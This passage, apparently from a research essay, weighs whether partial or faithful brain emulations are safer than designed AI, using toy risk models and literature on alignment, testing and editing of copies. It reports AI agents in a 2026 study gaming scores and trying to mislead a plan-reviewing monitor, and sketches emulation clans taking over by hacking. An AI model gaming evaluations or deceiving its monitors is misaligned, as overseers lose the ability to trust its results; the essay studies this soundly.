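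The model can represent this by making inherited values depend on whichever part is less accurate, so that *H* = *s*(20(min(*a*, *d*) − 0.85)). With the drives already perfect, inherited values depend only on the accuracy of the cortex, which becomes capable at 0.5 but supports human values only at 0.85. Danger on the drives-first route again reaches a peak of 0.94. Copying drives first avoids the dip in safety only if good drives can give decent motives to a cortex that is still fairly inaccurate.

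Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risk from emulation probably depends on the order of the research leading up to it. They suggest, more tentatively, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. This advice concerns the size of the first population of emulations, so a project could follow it and still copy the drives too late.

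### Correlated failures, degrees of ability and well-meaning harm

Model 1 assumes that engineering and inherited values fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much can depend on such an assumption. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincide.

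The protections in Model 1 could easily fail for the same reason. Dung and Mai point out that developers may be unwilling to pay a "safety tax", the cost of making a system safe. A company in a hurry might skimp on both alignment and the accuracy of its copy. If failures overlap as much as possible, the chance of good motivation is the larger of *E* and *H*, and the lowest point in the top row of the table drops from 0.22 to 0.14. If they overlap as little as possible, the lowest point stays at about 0.22. The ends don't change in either case, because only one protection is working at each, so correlation can deepen this dip but can't remove it.

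The treatment of ability is cruder. In Model 2 a copy either reaches human level or doesn't, although a machine that can keep accounts is much less worrying than one that can invent weapons. The main concern in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, and in Byrnes's comment on it, is copies that can work out new things. If that ability requires a more accurate copy than routine work does, the relevant capability threshold is higher and peak danger is lower. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, for instance, cuts peak danger from 0.94 to 0.67.

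Ability above the human level could change how the middle compares with the artificial end. Eth, like Bostrom, expects de novo AI to become more powerful than emulations. In the top row of the Model 1 table, the chance of bad motivation is 0.40 at the artificial end and 0.78 at the lowest point. If a badly motivated de novo AI would do more than about twice as much harm as a badly motivated partial copy, the expected harm is greater at the artificial end.

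Good motivation doesn't guarantee safety either. The 2026 memo warns that uploading might produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane", who could do harm while meaning well. Even kind emulations might be dangerous because of what other people do with them. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that if computing time is easy to steal, the arrival of emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states, and that slower computers would make its effects more gradual. A faithful copy with a 95% chance of good motives could therefore be much less than 95% likely to be safe.

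## Whether designed systems are easier to make safe than partly human ones

In Model 1, engineers had a 60% chance of giving a purely artificial machine good motivation, and that chance fell steadily as the machine became more like a brain. The figure was invented, but the idea behind it goes back to around 2011 to 2014, when writers comparing emulation with AI could picture an artificial machine whose makers had written down its goals and understood how it pursued them. The developers of today's most capable AI work very differently, so the chance for a purely artificial machine may not be that high, and safety may not fall as brain-like parts are added.

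### What a clean design offers

A route planner is a small example of a clean design. Its programmer defines the goal, such as the shortest driving time, and writes the procedure that searches for it. If it sends a lorry down a footpath, the programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. A human-level AI with a clean design would be vastly larger, but its makers would have the same advantages of having specified its goal and knowing how it worked.

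Supporters of emulation argued that we already understand how human minds behave. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom answered in part that people can also design an AI carefully so that they understand it. With enough understanding, they might even prove things about it.

Take a machine that can rewrite its own program. Will it keep the goals its makers gave it? An old argument says that it will, because a version of itself with different goals would do less for the goals it has now. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, describe a formal version of this argument, which holds under three conditions:

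- The machine judges possible futures by its present goals.
- It can predict how a change to itself would affect what it does later.
- Its goals do not themselves favour the change.

A programmer who has written every part of the machine has some hope of checking all three conditions. Once the machine learns for itself, they start to fail. A "model-free" learner, which picks up habits from reward without predicting the future, violates the first. Q-learning, a standard training method, violates the second, because the learner acts as if its later choices will always be the best ones and so ignores the possibility that its way of choosing will change. If the machine also has to learn its goals, the third may fail too.

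Even if a system's design is perfectly clean, its makers still have to choose its goal. In the standard example, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole Earth into them. Its makers might know its goal exactly and be able to prove that it would never change, which would be bad because the goal is harmful.

### How today's models compare with a brain

The developers of a large language model choose its general structure, collect an enormous amount of text and write a training procedure. A computer then adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until the model predicts the text well. Further training steers the model towards helpful answers and away from harmful ones. Nobody decides what a particular number is for. If the model flatters its users, the developers have no faulty line of code to correct, so they usually train it further.

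This is closer to what Bostrom feared than to what he hoped for. *Superintelligence 27* records that he thought faster computers were bad on balance, partly because they let people build machine intelligence with less understanding.

Everitt and colleagues called it "infamously hard" to understand exactly what a deep neural network has learned. They cited as a breakthrough a method that Katz and colleagues used in 2017 to verify the behaviour of networks of 300 units in eight layers. Even a small language model is far larger, with billions of adjustable numbers. Partial understanding can still be useful. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a language model's internal activity mediates its refusals, and engineers can edit that direction to change when the model refuses. But knowing how to control one behaviour falls far short of knowing what a machine would do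 with real power.

A trained network is clearly less messy than a model of a brain in some respects. Its units are nearly all alike and have no chemistry, and its developers have an exact record of every number in it. A brain has many kinds of cell, and modellers have to guess at much of what goes on between them. But neuroscientists have some idea what the large parts of a brain do, while researchers have to discover the functions inside a network after it has been trained. There is no common scale for comparing how messy the two are overall.

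A machine does not have to get messier as it becomes more brain-like. Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) point out in *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI* that a system can resemble the brain at one level and not at another. Networks with realistic neurons can carry out quite different computations, and different circuits can produce the same activity. Some features of the brain may also exist only because of the materials evolution had to work with. For instance, neurons communicate in brief electrical spikes, which might be unnecessary in a computer because copper carries signals better than cell membranes do. An engineer who copied the brain's way of learning but left out the spikes would have a system that is more brain-like than a language model and less messy than a brain. Eth's downward line for messiness may be right on average, but there will be exceptions.

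Farisco and colleagues conclude that brain-inspired AI raises some new ethical problems and makes some familiar ones worse, and they do not recommend such machines. Messiness matters to the dip in safety only insofar as it affects whether engineers can find out how a machine misbehaves and change it.

### Aligning machines that nobody designed in detail

Developers who cannot read a machine's goals can still test its behaviour and train it to behave better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied how far this goes when AI systems do the research. Two of the three work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so they are partly assessing the products of a company they work with, though they are frank about the limits of their findings.

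The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, they set five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work in parallel on a small model that anyone can download. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to train the small model, trained it for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could keep trying for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

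For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. A method that failed to improve on one test would score zero overall, however well it did on the others, so an agent couldn't win by exploiting the quirks of a single test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

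The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their top method also improved performance on a test they had not been working towards, and the methods chosen for further trials still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one test, the gains did not carry over. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven failures that the people tackled, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

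In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some training relevant to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had written a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model's score to 65% on an automated audit, in which an AI system draws the model into awkward situations. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% on the same audit. Coming this close with so little data is impressive, but neither score is near 100%.

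The agents did not need a clean design. They mostly trained the models and measured what happened, and their success came from good tests and many attempts that each took few resources. This method reduces observed failures, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to align de novo AI, but it does not provide the understanding Bostrom wanted, which would be deep enough for proof.

It also leaves large gaps. On sycophancy, the full system achieved only about 23% of the possible improvement in one comparison run and 29% in another. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they note that fixing one failure can worsen another. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, which makes each attempt slow and costly. Other failures have no test because nobody has seen them yet.

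A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the reported methods came from a cheating attempt. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more strongly driven to score well might tamper with the scoring itself.

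*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if every agent were honest. Some alignment work consists of "fuzzy" tasks, where people find it hard to tell good work from bad. AI agents doing this work could make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors noticed. The developers would then have an unsafe machine and a persuasive body of research concluding that it was safe. Finding no solution would be better, because the developers would know they didn't have one.

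Engineers, then, clearly have some chance of success against a familiar failure that has good tests. But *e* in Model 1 is the chance of giving a machine as capable as a person good motivation, including in situations that nobody thought to test. That is harder, and no experiment yet supports a figure like 0.6 for it.

### Whether engineers can work on the middle too

If engineers can make progress on machines they don't understand, they might also make progress on partial brain copies. A brain model in a computer is in some ways much easier to study than a brain. An experimenter can record every simulated neuron at every moment and silence a group of them to see what changes. She can also save the program's state, ask the program a question, then restore the saved state and ask again in different words. The restored copy has no memory of the first interview, so it can't remember an earlier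 lie and stick to it as a person could.

She could do all of this with a language model too. In both cases she has complete access but very incomplete understanding, so the partial copy isn't obviously harder to work on.

Designed and partly human systems differ in practical ways. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could make about 150 attempts at each failure because an attempt took half an hour on one processor. The Fudan simulation of a human brain needed some 14,000 processors, and retraining a system that size 150 times in a few days would be impractical. A neuromorphic AI that borrowed only the cortex's learning rules might need far less computing power, so the obstacle is worst for the most detailed copies. Engineers would also need new tests, because the existing ones cover failures that people have already noticed in language models, and a half-copied brain might fail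 in other ways. If a copy were close enough to a person to suffer, its makers ought to hesitate before putting it through thousands of hostile interviews.

Each edit to a partly human system also reduces the confidence that comes from its likeness to a human. Suppose engineers have a fairly accurate copy of an irritable man and turn down the circuits behind his temper. They may also have weakened his readiness to object when he sees something wrong, and nobody has ever met a person with exactly that alteration. Bostrom's doubt about modified emulations applies here. Model 1 treats engineering and inherited values as independent protections, but in a partly human machine, strengthening one may weaken the other.

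Still, the assumption that the engineers' chance falls to zero looks too harsh. Suppose they lose only half of it over the whole range, so that *E* = *e*(1 − *f*/2), with *e* = 0.6 and *m* = 0.85 as before. The lowest chance of good motivation then rises from 0.22 to 0.41. If *e* is also only 0.3, because nobody is very good at aligning artificial machines either, the curve starts at 0.30 and never falls below 0.21. These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, but they show how quickly the dip shrinks if one doubts both that clean designs are available and that engineers can't align brain-like ones.

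### Treating a brain-like machine as a kind of person

Some researchers go further and argue that likeness to a human would help engineers. *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (Jilk, Herd, Read and colleagues, 2017) discusses AGI built by working out the brain's essential computations and reproducing them. The paper uses "neuromorphic" broadly enough to include most of the deep learning at Google DeepMind, so its subject overlaps with what others would call de novo AI.

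Jilk and colleagues think it is appropriate to explain a machine in human terms if its design comes from human cognition, although AI researchers usually warn against anthropomorphism. Knowledge of how people think, and of what goes wrong when they think badly, is evidence about such a machine. A teacher who has watched a hundred children learn to share could have useful insight into it that she could not offer about a route planner.

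Jilk and colleagues also reject the charge that brain-based AI is especially dangerous because nobody could prove it safe. In their view nobody could prove any AGI safe, because the real world is too unpredictable and there is no general way to compute in advance whether an action will turn out well. Everitt and colleagues, reviewing the dispute a year later, also gave the opposing case that a neuromorphic AGI may lack the safeguards of an exact copy of a human brain. They left open whether mathematical work would ever give guarantees better than the trust we might place in an emulation or a neuromorphic machine. The recent progress by Chen and colleagues rests on testing and involves no such guarantee, which so far favours Jilk and colleagues on this point. However, the lack of a guarantee only lowers the estimated safety of fully artificial systems and gives no reason to think partly human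 ones are safer.

Jilk and colleagues propose making partly human systems safer by giving them social drives. A human infant is curious and seeks company before it has any concepts, and these inborn drives shape what it later learns. They would give a brain-like AI drives such as caring for others, belonging and cooperating, and then bring it up among varied, well-meaning people who set it moral examples. Jilk took the idea further in *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, where he calls for an AGI that is neuromorphic throughout and raised much like a child. He argues that trying to capture human interests in a reward formula is surely hopeless.

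Another proposed precaution is to give the system drives that can be satisfied, as hunger can. Suppose a paperclip machine gets 1 unit of reward for its first paperclip, half a unit for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on. Its total reward can never reach 2, and after ten paperclips it has over 99.9% of that limit, so it would gain almost nothing by seizing a steelworks to make more. This is a sensible precaution, since the worst side effects seem to come from pursuing a goal to extremes. But a machine that wanted to be quite certain of keeping its ten paperclips might seize the steelworks anyway.

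Jilk and colleagues (2017) suggest that drives towards social interaction may be essential for developing human-like intelligence. They therefore dispute the orthogonality thesis, the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, at least for machines built on the brain's plan. If they are right, a partial copy that lacked social drives would never grow very capable, and the capability and value thresholds would lie close together. In Model 2, that would remove most of the danger. However, a machine might get its abilities some other way. Language models have become highly capable by learning from what people have written, without a childhood. The claim is more plausible for a machine that starts with nothing and has to learn as an infant does than for one copied from an adult's cortex, which already contains the results of a childhood.

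Seth Herd, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote in *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* that he still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its "rather optimistic conclusions", which he had only half accepted at the time as a compromise with his co-authors. He thinks people have elaborate inborn mechanisms that create and maintain their concern for others. These mechanisms are weak or missing in psychopaths, and he thinks every AI system built or conceived so far lacks them.

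A machine's resemblance to a human can mislead people if its drives differ from ours. Suppose a machine has an accurate copy of a human cortex and a single artificial drive, to predict share prices. A colleague tells it in tears that his company is about to collapse. The machine understands grief, because a cortex can learn to, and it may say exactly the right thing before it sells the company's shares. Anyone listening would have mistaken its tact for kindness, since the two go together in most people. The colleague would have been more wary of a machine that seemed alien throughout.

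Comparing AI with humans can teach people what to fear in a capable machine, because humans are deceptive, goal-directed, hard to predict and sometimes very dangerous. Herd doesn't reject such comparisons, but he objects to inferring that a machine is harmless because a person who behaved similarly would probably be harmless. Human likeness is therefore a fair guide to what a partial copy might be able to do, but it reveals little about what the copy wants unless somebody has checked that it has the human drives.

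### Building in social instincts on purpose

One response is to build human-like social instincts into the designed system. In *Two paths forward*, a post in his series on the safety of brain-like AGI, Byrnes describes two ways people might align such a machine. In "Controlled AGI", engineers try to shape more or less directly what the machine is trying to do. In "Social-instinct AGI", they first work out how some of the inborn drives in the human steering subsystem operate, then build similar ones into the machine.

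The social-instinct path differs from hoping that a copy will inherit good values. In *Two subsystems*, another post in the series, Byrnes argues that the programmers of a brain-like AGI could give it almost any drive, such as kindness towards friends or, in his own example, predicting share prices correctly. He expects that, unless people work to prevent this, there will be machines that think like brains but have radically non-human, dangerous motivations. He therefore accepts the low middle of the J-curve as a forecast of what careless builders will do, and intends the social-instinct path for more careful ones.

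*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues for starting from human drives on the grounds that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. The argument shows that the goal is possible but not how likely we are to reach it. People with ordinary instincts have also brought about some very bad outcomes.

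Engineers could also use the same science in a less demanding way, without copying the brain's architecture. Everitt and colleagues describe a proposal by Sarma and Hay, who note that much of what humans value rests on circuits that all mammals share. Engineers could describe those shared values and give them to a machine learning system as a starting assumption, and the system would fill in the details by observing what people do. It might need fewer examples as a result. If this worked, it would make artificial machines safer too, so it could raise both the middle of the curve and its left end.

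All these proposals depend on understanding how the instincts work, which researchers have not yet figured out. Herd calls Byrnes's attempt to reverse-engineer them "extensive and lonely". Until someone succeeds, engineers who want a compassionate machine have to rely on training and upbringing, and neither is sure to produce compassion in a machine without an inborn capacity for it.

Even if the 2017 approach succeeded, Herd sees a second reason why it would be inadequate. Human instincts keep people reasonably decent within a particular kind of society, and an AGI would not live in it. He points out that atrocities depend partly on ordinary people, some of whom know better but go along with their neighbours because resisting would hurt their families. A machine would face different pressures, and it might also think much faster than we do. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of how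 neuroscience might help, doubts that we could predict even a detailed brain simulation if it ran much faster than a human. A machine with well-made social instincts might live through a month between one of our sentences and the next, and we have no human experience from which to judge how patient it would be.

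## What a faithful copy must keep to keep human values

Copying a brain might avoid the difficulty of building social instincts, since the copy would reproduce whatever makes a particular person kind, even if its makers didn't understand it. Model 1's estimate that a faithful copy has a 95% chance of good motivation rests on this idea. The estimate is reasonable only if the copy includes everything in the brain that kindness depends on, and if the kindness survives what people then do with the copy.

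### Beyond wiring and fast signals

A neuron combines the electrical signals it receives and, if they are strong enough, fires within milliseconds. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, researchers have for decades known the equations for this process and checked them against experiments. A program that combined these equations with an exact wiring diagram might follow a question and begin a sensible reply, but much of what makes a person care about the answer happens more slowly.

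The table lists the slower processes that seem most relevant to values, including the hormones and changing connections that Schons considers necessary. The middle column summarizes textbook neuroscience. The last column is inference, because nobody has a human copy in which to test the effects of removing these processes.

| What the copy lacks | Its part in motivation | What would probably suffer first |
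|---|---|---|
| Changes in synapses, over minutes to weeks | Link people, places and actions to good or bad experiences | Ability, if learning stops; character, if learning continues by different rules |
| Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin | Adjust how strongly large groups of neurons respond to rewards and threats | Both, if they are absent; character, if they are present at the wrong strength |
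| Hormones | Shift appetite, stress, sexual interest and care for children | Character |
| Slow changes in gene activity, over hours or longer | Help to make memories and moods last | Long-term memory, then character |
| Signals from the body | Supply hunger, pain, tiredness and the physical side of emotion | Character |

The innate drive circuits beneath the cortex have to be there too, since many of these processes act on them.

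A slightly altered process can be harder to notice than a missing one. Imagine a copy of a hospital nurse whose synapses cannot change. She would forget each patient within minutes, and the hospital would soon notice. Now suppose her synapses do change, but she learns quickly from praise and slowly from a patient's distress. She could go on doing her job well while her reasons for doing it changed.

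The memo offers indirect evidence that character is sensitive to small chemical differences. SSRIs, common antidepressants that act on serotonin, alter people's emotional processing. A change to one amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects cognitive style. By contrast, some patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The memo concludes that a copy with slightly wrong learning rules would probably remain coherent but differ from the original in the way a person changes after taking a drug for a long time.

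The conclusion is plausible, but these examples don't establish it. An SSRI affects both moment-to-moment signalling and learning, so we can't tell from its effects which process a copy would most need to get right. Also, none of the examples measures kindness.

Brain scans could easily miss the relevant chemistry. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but cannot distinguish the receptor proteins that determine how it responds to a neuromodulator. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can see fine detail, can identify up to about 20 kinds of molecule in successive rounds of staining. Scanning also destroys the brain, so a team could not go back to look for a molecule it later learned it needed.

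Bodily signals are the hardest to judge. Fear normally comes with a racing heart, and sensing it seems to be part of what makes danger feel urgent. A copy without a simulated heart might describe a danger correctly but feel little need to act. But a copy that never felt hungry or tired would also have fewer reasons to be selfish. Leaving out the body could therefore remove both good and bad motives, and nobody knows in what proportion.

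### A copy that is right for thirty seconds

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hypothetical copy that behaves just like a human for thirty seconds and then slowly diverges, because its makers replaced the brain's learning rules with substitutes that work about as well. The copied nurse is an example of how this could happen.

Suppose a patient tells the copy of a clinician that his leg hurts. The copy answers warmly, asks where, and reaches for his chart. These responses draw on habits and memories that were already in the clinician's brain when it was scanned, so the copy can get them all right even if it has none of the rules by which human brains learn.

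Over the next few hours, she has many such conversations, and each one changes her synapses a little. The living nurse finds a patient's relief rewarding, which strengthens her habit of listening. Suppose the copy's substitute rule instead mostly strengthens whatever finishes the task soonest. By the afternoon, the copy interrupts people. A few days later, she still writes excellent notes, but she sedates the patients who complain.

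Small errors can add up quickly. Suppose her concern for patients starts at a score of 100, and every thirty seconds of experience shifts it by 0.1. An eight-hour working day contains 960 such shifts. If they are all downwards, the score falls by 96 points. If they are equally likely to go up or down, they mostly cancel out, and the typical change is only about 3 points (0.1 × √960).

Real brains also have processes that pull them back towards their usual state. If such a process removed 1% of the accumulated error in each interval, even a steady downward drift would level off at 10 points, where each correction cancels the next error. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the copy reproduces these processes, which may themselves be among the slow chemical ones it lacks.

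A thirty-second test would miss the drift in all three cases. Even if the copy's makers ran the test a thousand times from the same saved state and the score never varied by more than a tenth of a point, their precise measurement would cover only her behavior at the start of her shift.

The first impressive demonstrations of a human emulation may well be tests of this kind. The memo points out that most demonstrations of brain emulation so far, and most estimates of what a human emulation would require, leave out long-term learning. Models without it might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Even a fluent conversation with one would give almost no evidence about how a version that could learn would turn out.

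The human learning rules are difficult to get right because researchers cannot watch synapses change at fine enough resolution. They would need to image the same synapse repeatedly over several days in an intact brain, but their highest-resolution methods destroy the tissue. Researchers can repeatedly measure neurons grown in a dish, but these may not behave as they would in a living person.

According to the memo, individuals probably differ mostly in their wiring and share broadly the same learning rules. If so, a team could work out the rules once and reuse them for each new copy, but one mistake in the rules could make every copy drift in the same direction.

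### Testing a copy's character

A team could begin by comparing the copy with the original. Present scanning methods kill the original, so the team would have to test the nurse before the scan and save the results. The comparison would become less informative over time. Had she lived, the nurse would also have changed over the following year, perhaps becoming more patient or more cynical, so nobody could say which changes in the copy were errors.

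Even this comparison may not be possible at first. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their makers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains. Testers could then check only whether a copy behaves within the normal human range, which includes some very unpleasant people.

Eth recommends psychological screening, which would draw on long experience with callous and manipulative people. However, psychologists rely on patterns that hold among humans. For example, someone who comforts a crying child usually cares that the child is upset, but a copy with errors in its neuromodulators might comfort the child without caring. Eth presents screening as a reason for optimism but doesn't test how well it would work.

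Testers could also stage temptations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation based on scans of thousands of volunteers. The company that makes her repeatedly tricks her into believing she has escaped into the real world, then gives her apparent opportunities to copy herself, change her own goals or kill her enemies. It also puts her through betrayal, bereavement and exclusion to see whether her goals change under strain. Whenever she makes a bad choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again.

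Tests like these are much better than a friendly interview, because they cover long periods and situations in which Emma would gain from behaving badly. But the company uses the results to alter her until she passes. After thousands of adjustments, her good conduct is better evidence of what the company selected for than of any kindness she inherited from the volunteers. She might have become kind, or merely unusually good at behaving well in the company's tests. To find out, the company would have to hold back some tests and never use them to adjust her.

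Rare failures are hard to rule out, even with tests run honestly. If a copy resists all of 300 independent temptations, the usual 95% confidence bound still allows a failure rate of about 1%. That might be acceptable in one employee, but if the makers ran 10,000 copies and each faced one temptation, as many as 100 might give in. The bound also assumes that real temptations resemble the staged ones, and nobody can safely test the most important case, in which a copy has real power over people.

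Long tests would also be expensive. The memo estimates that running one emulation would cost roughly $40,000 an hour at current prices, at up to about five times human speed. At that speed, a year of the copy's life would take 73 days and cost about $70 million. Watching it for 20 years, to see whether it became a different person as it aged, would take four years and cost $1.4 billion. Cheaper computers would reduce the cost, but a team in a race would still be tempted to test for only a week.

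Some developers might refuse to run such tests. Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to argue that her treatment would be gravely wrong if she had a mind like ours. Their argument is a problem for careful developers, because the case against running tests that might show a copy is safe gets stronger as the copy becomes more human.

### How much error decency can bear

Eth thinks a brain can tolerate small errors, while Bostrom thinks an emulation may need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to do useful work. Both could be true, since a brain might tolerate many small errors and still lose its values at a level of damage that left most of its skills intact.

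The evidence of resilience is mostly about ability. A patient's ability to speak after losing brain tissue doesn't show that his concern for others would survive the same loss, and clinical cases suggest that a person can lose one without the other. The effects of drugs and genes lend some support to Bostrom's view, since small chemical changes can alter someone's personality but leave them able to work.

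But personality can change a good deal without any loss of decency. Millions of people take SSRIs, which can change personality, and what they care about remains recognisably human. A copy that differed from its original only as much as these people differ from their former selves would fail as a copy of that individual but might still be safe. The value threshold in Model 1 concerns recognisably human motivation, which could survive in a copy too crude to preserve one person's character. Evidence that character is fragile therefore doesn't by itself place the value threshold near the top of the fidelity scale.

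This reassurance holds only if the errors stay within the range that living bodies produce. A pill changes one system in an otherwise intact brain, and the rest of the brain adjusts, but a copy might have a hundred systems slightly wrong at once. According to the memo, faulty learning rules could push a copy into states that are impossible in a biological brain. Nobody can estimate how kind a person would be in such a state, because no person has ever been in one.

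*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* supports the view that decency depends on many separate features of the brain with examples its author calls somewhat fanciful. The author says a stronger version would cite real people with brain abnormalities. For now, Bostrom's ordering seems more likely than the reverse, because employers can see faults in a copy's work sooner than faults in its motives. We don't know how large the gap is, and so how high the danger peaks in Model 2.

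### The limits of a perfect copy

Even if a team solves all these problems and copies someone exactly, the copy may be unkind, as people often are. Benjamin Hilton (2022), in *Whole brain emulation*, a review for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that a copy would probably have motives similar to those of the original brain. But he adds that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel, so inheriting their motives is far from certain to be a good thing.

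Choosing the right person to emulate might help. Eth expects early emulations to be more ethical than average, because most people would rather upload someone better than themselves than someone worse, and because the choice would attract public debate. He concedes that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded anyway. A volunteer also has to agree to die, or at least to risk it. People who are dying, very devoted or very ambitious might agree, but an employer who wanted an ordinary, contented person with good judgement might have trouble finding one.

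A commenter on *Superintelligence 27* proposed learning from elephants, which are intelligent but don't hunt or make war, so an emulation of one might lack some of the traits that make us dangerous. Another commenter replied that elephants are not very intelligent by human standards. Even if that is right, a faithful copy of a human brain would include whatever traits our ancestors needed for hunting and fighting.

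A copy of a good person might not stay good. Hilton doubts that human motives would necessarily last in such an alien environment. Most people have friends who notice when they are behaving badly, and they meet others who can say no to them. At the thousandfold speed that Hanson estimated, a copy would experience about a week while a colleague took a ten-minute break, so it could hardly rely on that colleague for company or criticism.

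At the memo's lower figure of five times human speed, the break would last 50 minutes for the emulation, which is tolerable. The memo also estimates that each emulation would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips. If the memo is right, the first copies would be too slow and too few to become a nation of isolated geniuses. That reduces the immediate danger, but also the benefit that Salamon and Eth hoped for from fast emulations working on safety.

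Another kind of risk is that a clan of copies of one person could take over, which according to Salamon they could do by economic means or by hacking. They would coordinate more easily than human conspirators because they would start with the same aims and memories, but they would also share the same blind spots. If the original person tended to feel exempt from rules, no copy would be likely to object when the clan broke them.

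Hilton thinks emulations might still be easier to understand than other human-level AI, because we have so much experience of human minds. The memo's objection is that we can see far more of what happens inside language models and will have put much more effort into designing and testing them. Experience of ordinary people should help us judge a copy that lives like an employee, but it should help much less with one that has spent a thousand subjective years running a laboratory.

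### Editing and selection

A perfect copy may not stay perfect for long, because people would have strong reasons to change it. Salamon compares the brain to spaghetti code, which is so tangled that it is hard to improve one part without disturbing others. But she notes that evolution improved brains by trying variations, and that people could do the same with emulations. Once they found a variation that worked, they could install it on every available computer. They would judge whether it worked by whatever they had measured, probably performance.

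The copies might resist harmful edits. Eth says every modification would carry some risk of changing their values, but presumes that they would avoid becoming people they didn't want to be. They would be better at this if they could predict the effects of an edit. According to the memo, that will probably be very hard, perhaps harder than for an artificial system whose design we control. If one amino acid can affect how a person thinks, making that person much more intelligent could affect almost anything about them.

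A series of edits could also defeat this kind of caution. Each new version might approve the next small change, and the hundredth version might care about things that would have horrified the first. It would be safer to have an unedited copy of the original judge every proposed edit, provided she kept the authority to refuse. The later versions would be cleverer than her and might come to see her as an obstacle.

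Saved copies offer another protection. Salamon imagines people saving themselves at a moment of peak productivity and restarting from that point whenever they begin to feel different. The hospital could restart the copied nurse every morning to limit her drift to a single day. She would also lose her memories of each day, including anything she had learned from her mistakes. Salamon jokes that "Big Brother" could use the same technique to keep people's goals in a particular arrangement. The company Bradley and Saad describe does something similar with Emma, restoring her to states in which she works best. For many office jobs, it lets her believe that she has just returned from a pleasant holiday. It also gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values, which removes a habit that might have corrected a bad edit.

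Values can change across a population even if nobody edits any minds. Eth describes the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which renting emulations is cheaper than hiring people. Firms make more copies of the highest-earning workers, and choose training and mental tweaks by their effect on profit. Eth admits that this pressure would probably overwhelm any early preference for ethical people.

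Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten of the first emulations care about the people their work affects. They sometimes turn down profitable but harmful jobs, so in each round of copying firms make 10% fewer copies of them than of the others. After 20 rounds, about half the population still cares. After 50 rounds, about 4% does, although no individual's values have changed.

Hanson expects some of the selected traits to be good. In Eth's summary, most emulations would be more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and there is at least weak evidence that they would be more law-abiding and trustworthy. But employers pay for these qualities, and a worker can be trustworthy towards her employer while helping it cheat everyone else. Salamon cites an essay by Bostrom about a similar possibility, a competitive world in which people can engineer job skills separately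 from the human traits that usually accompany them.

Profit would drive selection only if emulations were cheap. By the memo's estimates, an hour of an emulation's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior human employee's, and purpose-built AI would do nearly all such work for less. Hanson's scenario assumes that emulation arrives long before de novo AI, which now looks unlikely. If emulations are rare and expensive, governments or laboratories will probably decide which minds to copy, and they may select for obedience more than for profit.

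Model 1 can show how these doubts add up. In it, a faithful copy starts with a 0.95 chance of good motivation. If the original person's faults, the strain of digital life, editing and selection each carry an independent one-in-ten chance of making things go wrong, the overall chance falls to 0.95 × 0.9⁴, or 0.62, barely above the 0.60 for a purely artificial machine.

That comparison is unfair to the copy, because people can also edit and select artificial machines. If those two dangers apply equally to both, the artificial machine falls to 0.49 and the copy remains modestly ahead. A partial copy of a person would face all four dangers on top of its existing errors, which would lower the bottom of the dip from 0.22 to about 0.14.

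## Where the brain's drives lie and why a partial copy may leave them out

A copy might also lack human motivation from the start because its makers left out the parts of the brain that produce it. Steven Byrnes's theory of the brain gives the most specific reason they might do this. In his theory, ability and motivation come from two different kinds of tissue, and researchers could probably work out the tissue behind ability much sooner. If the theory is right, the capability threshold is below the value threshold because of how brains are built.

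### Learning and steering

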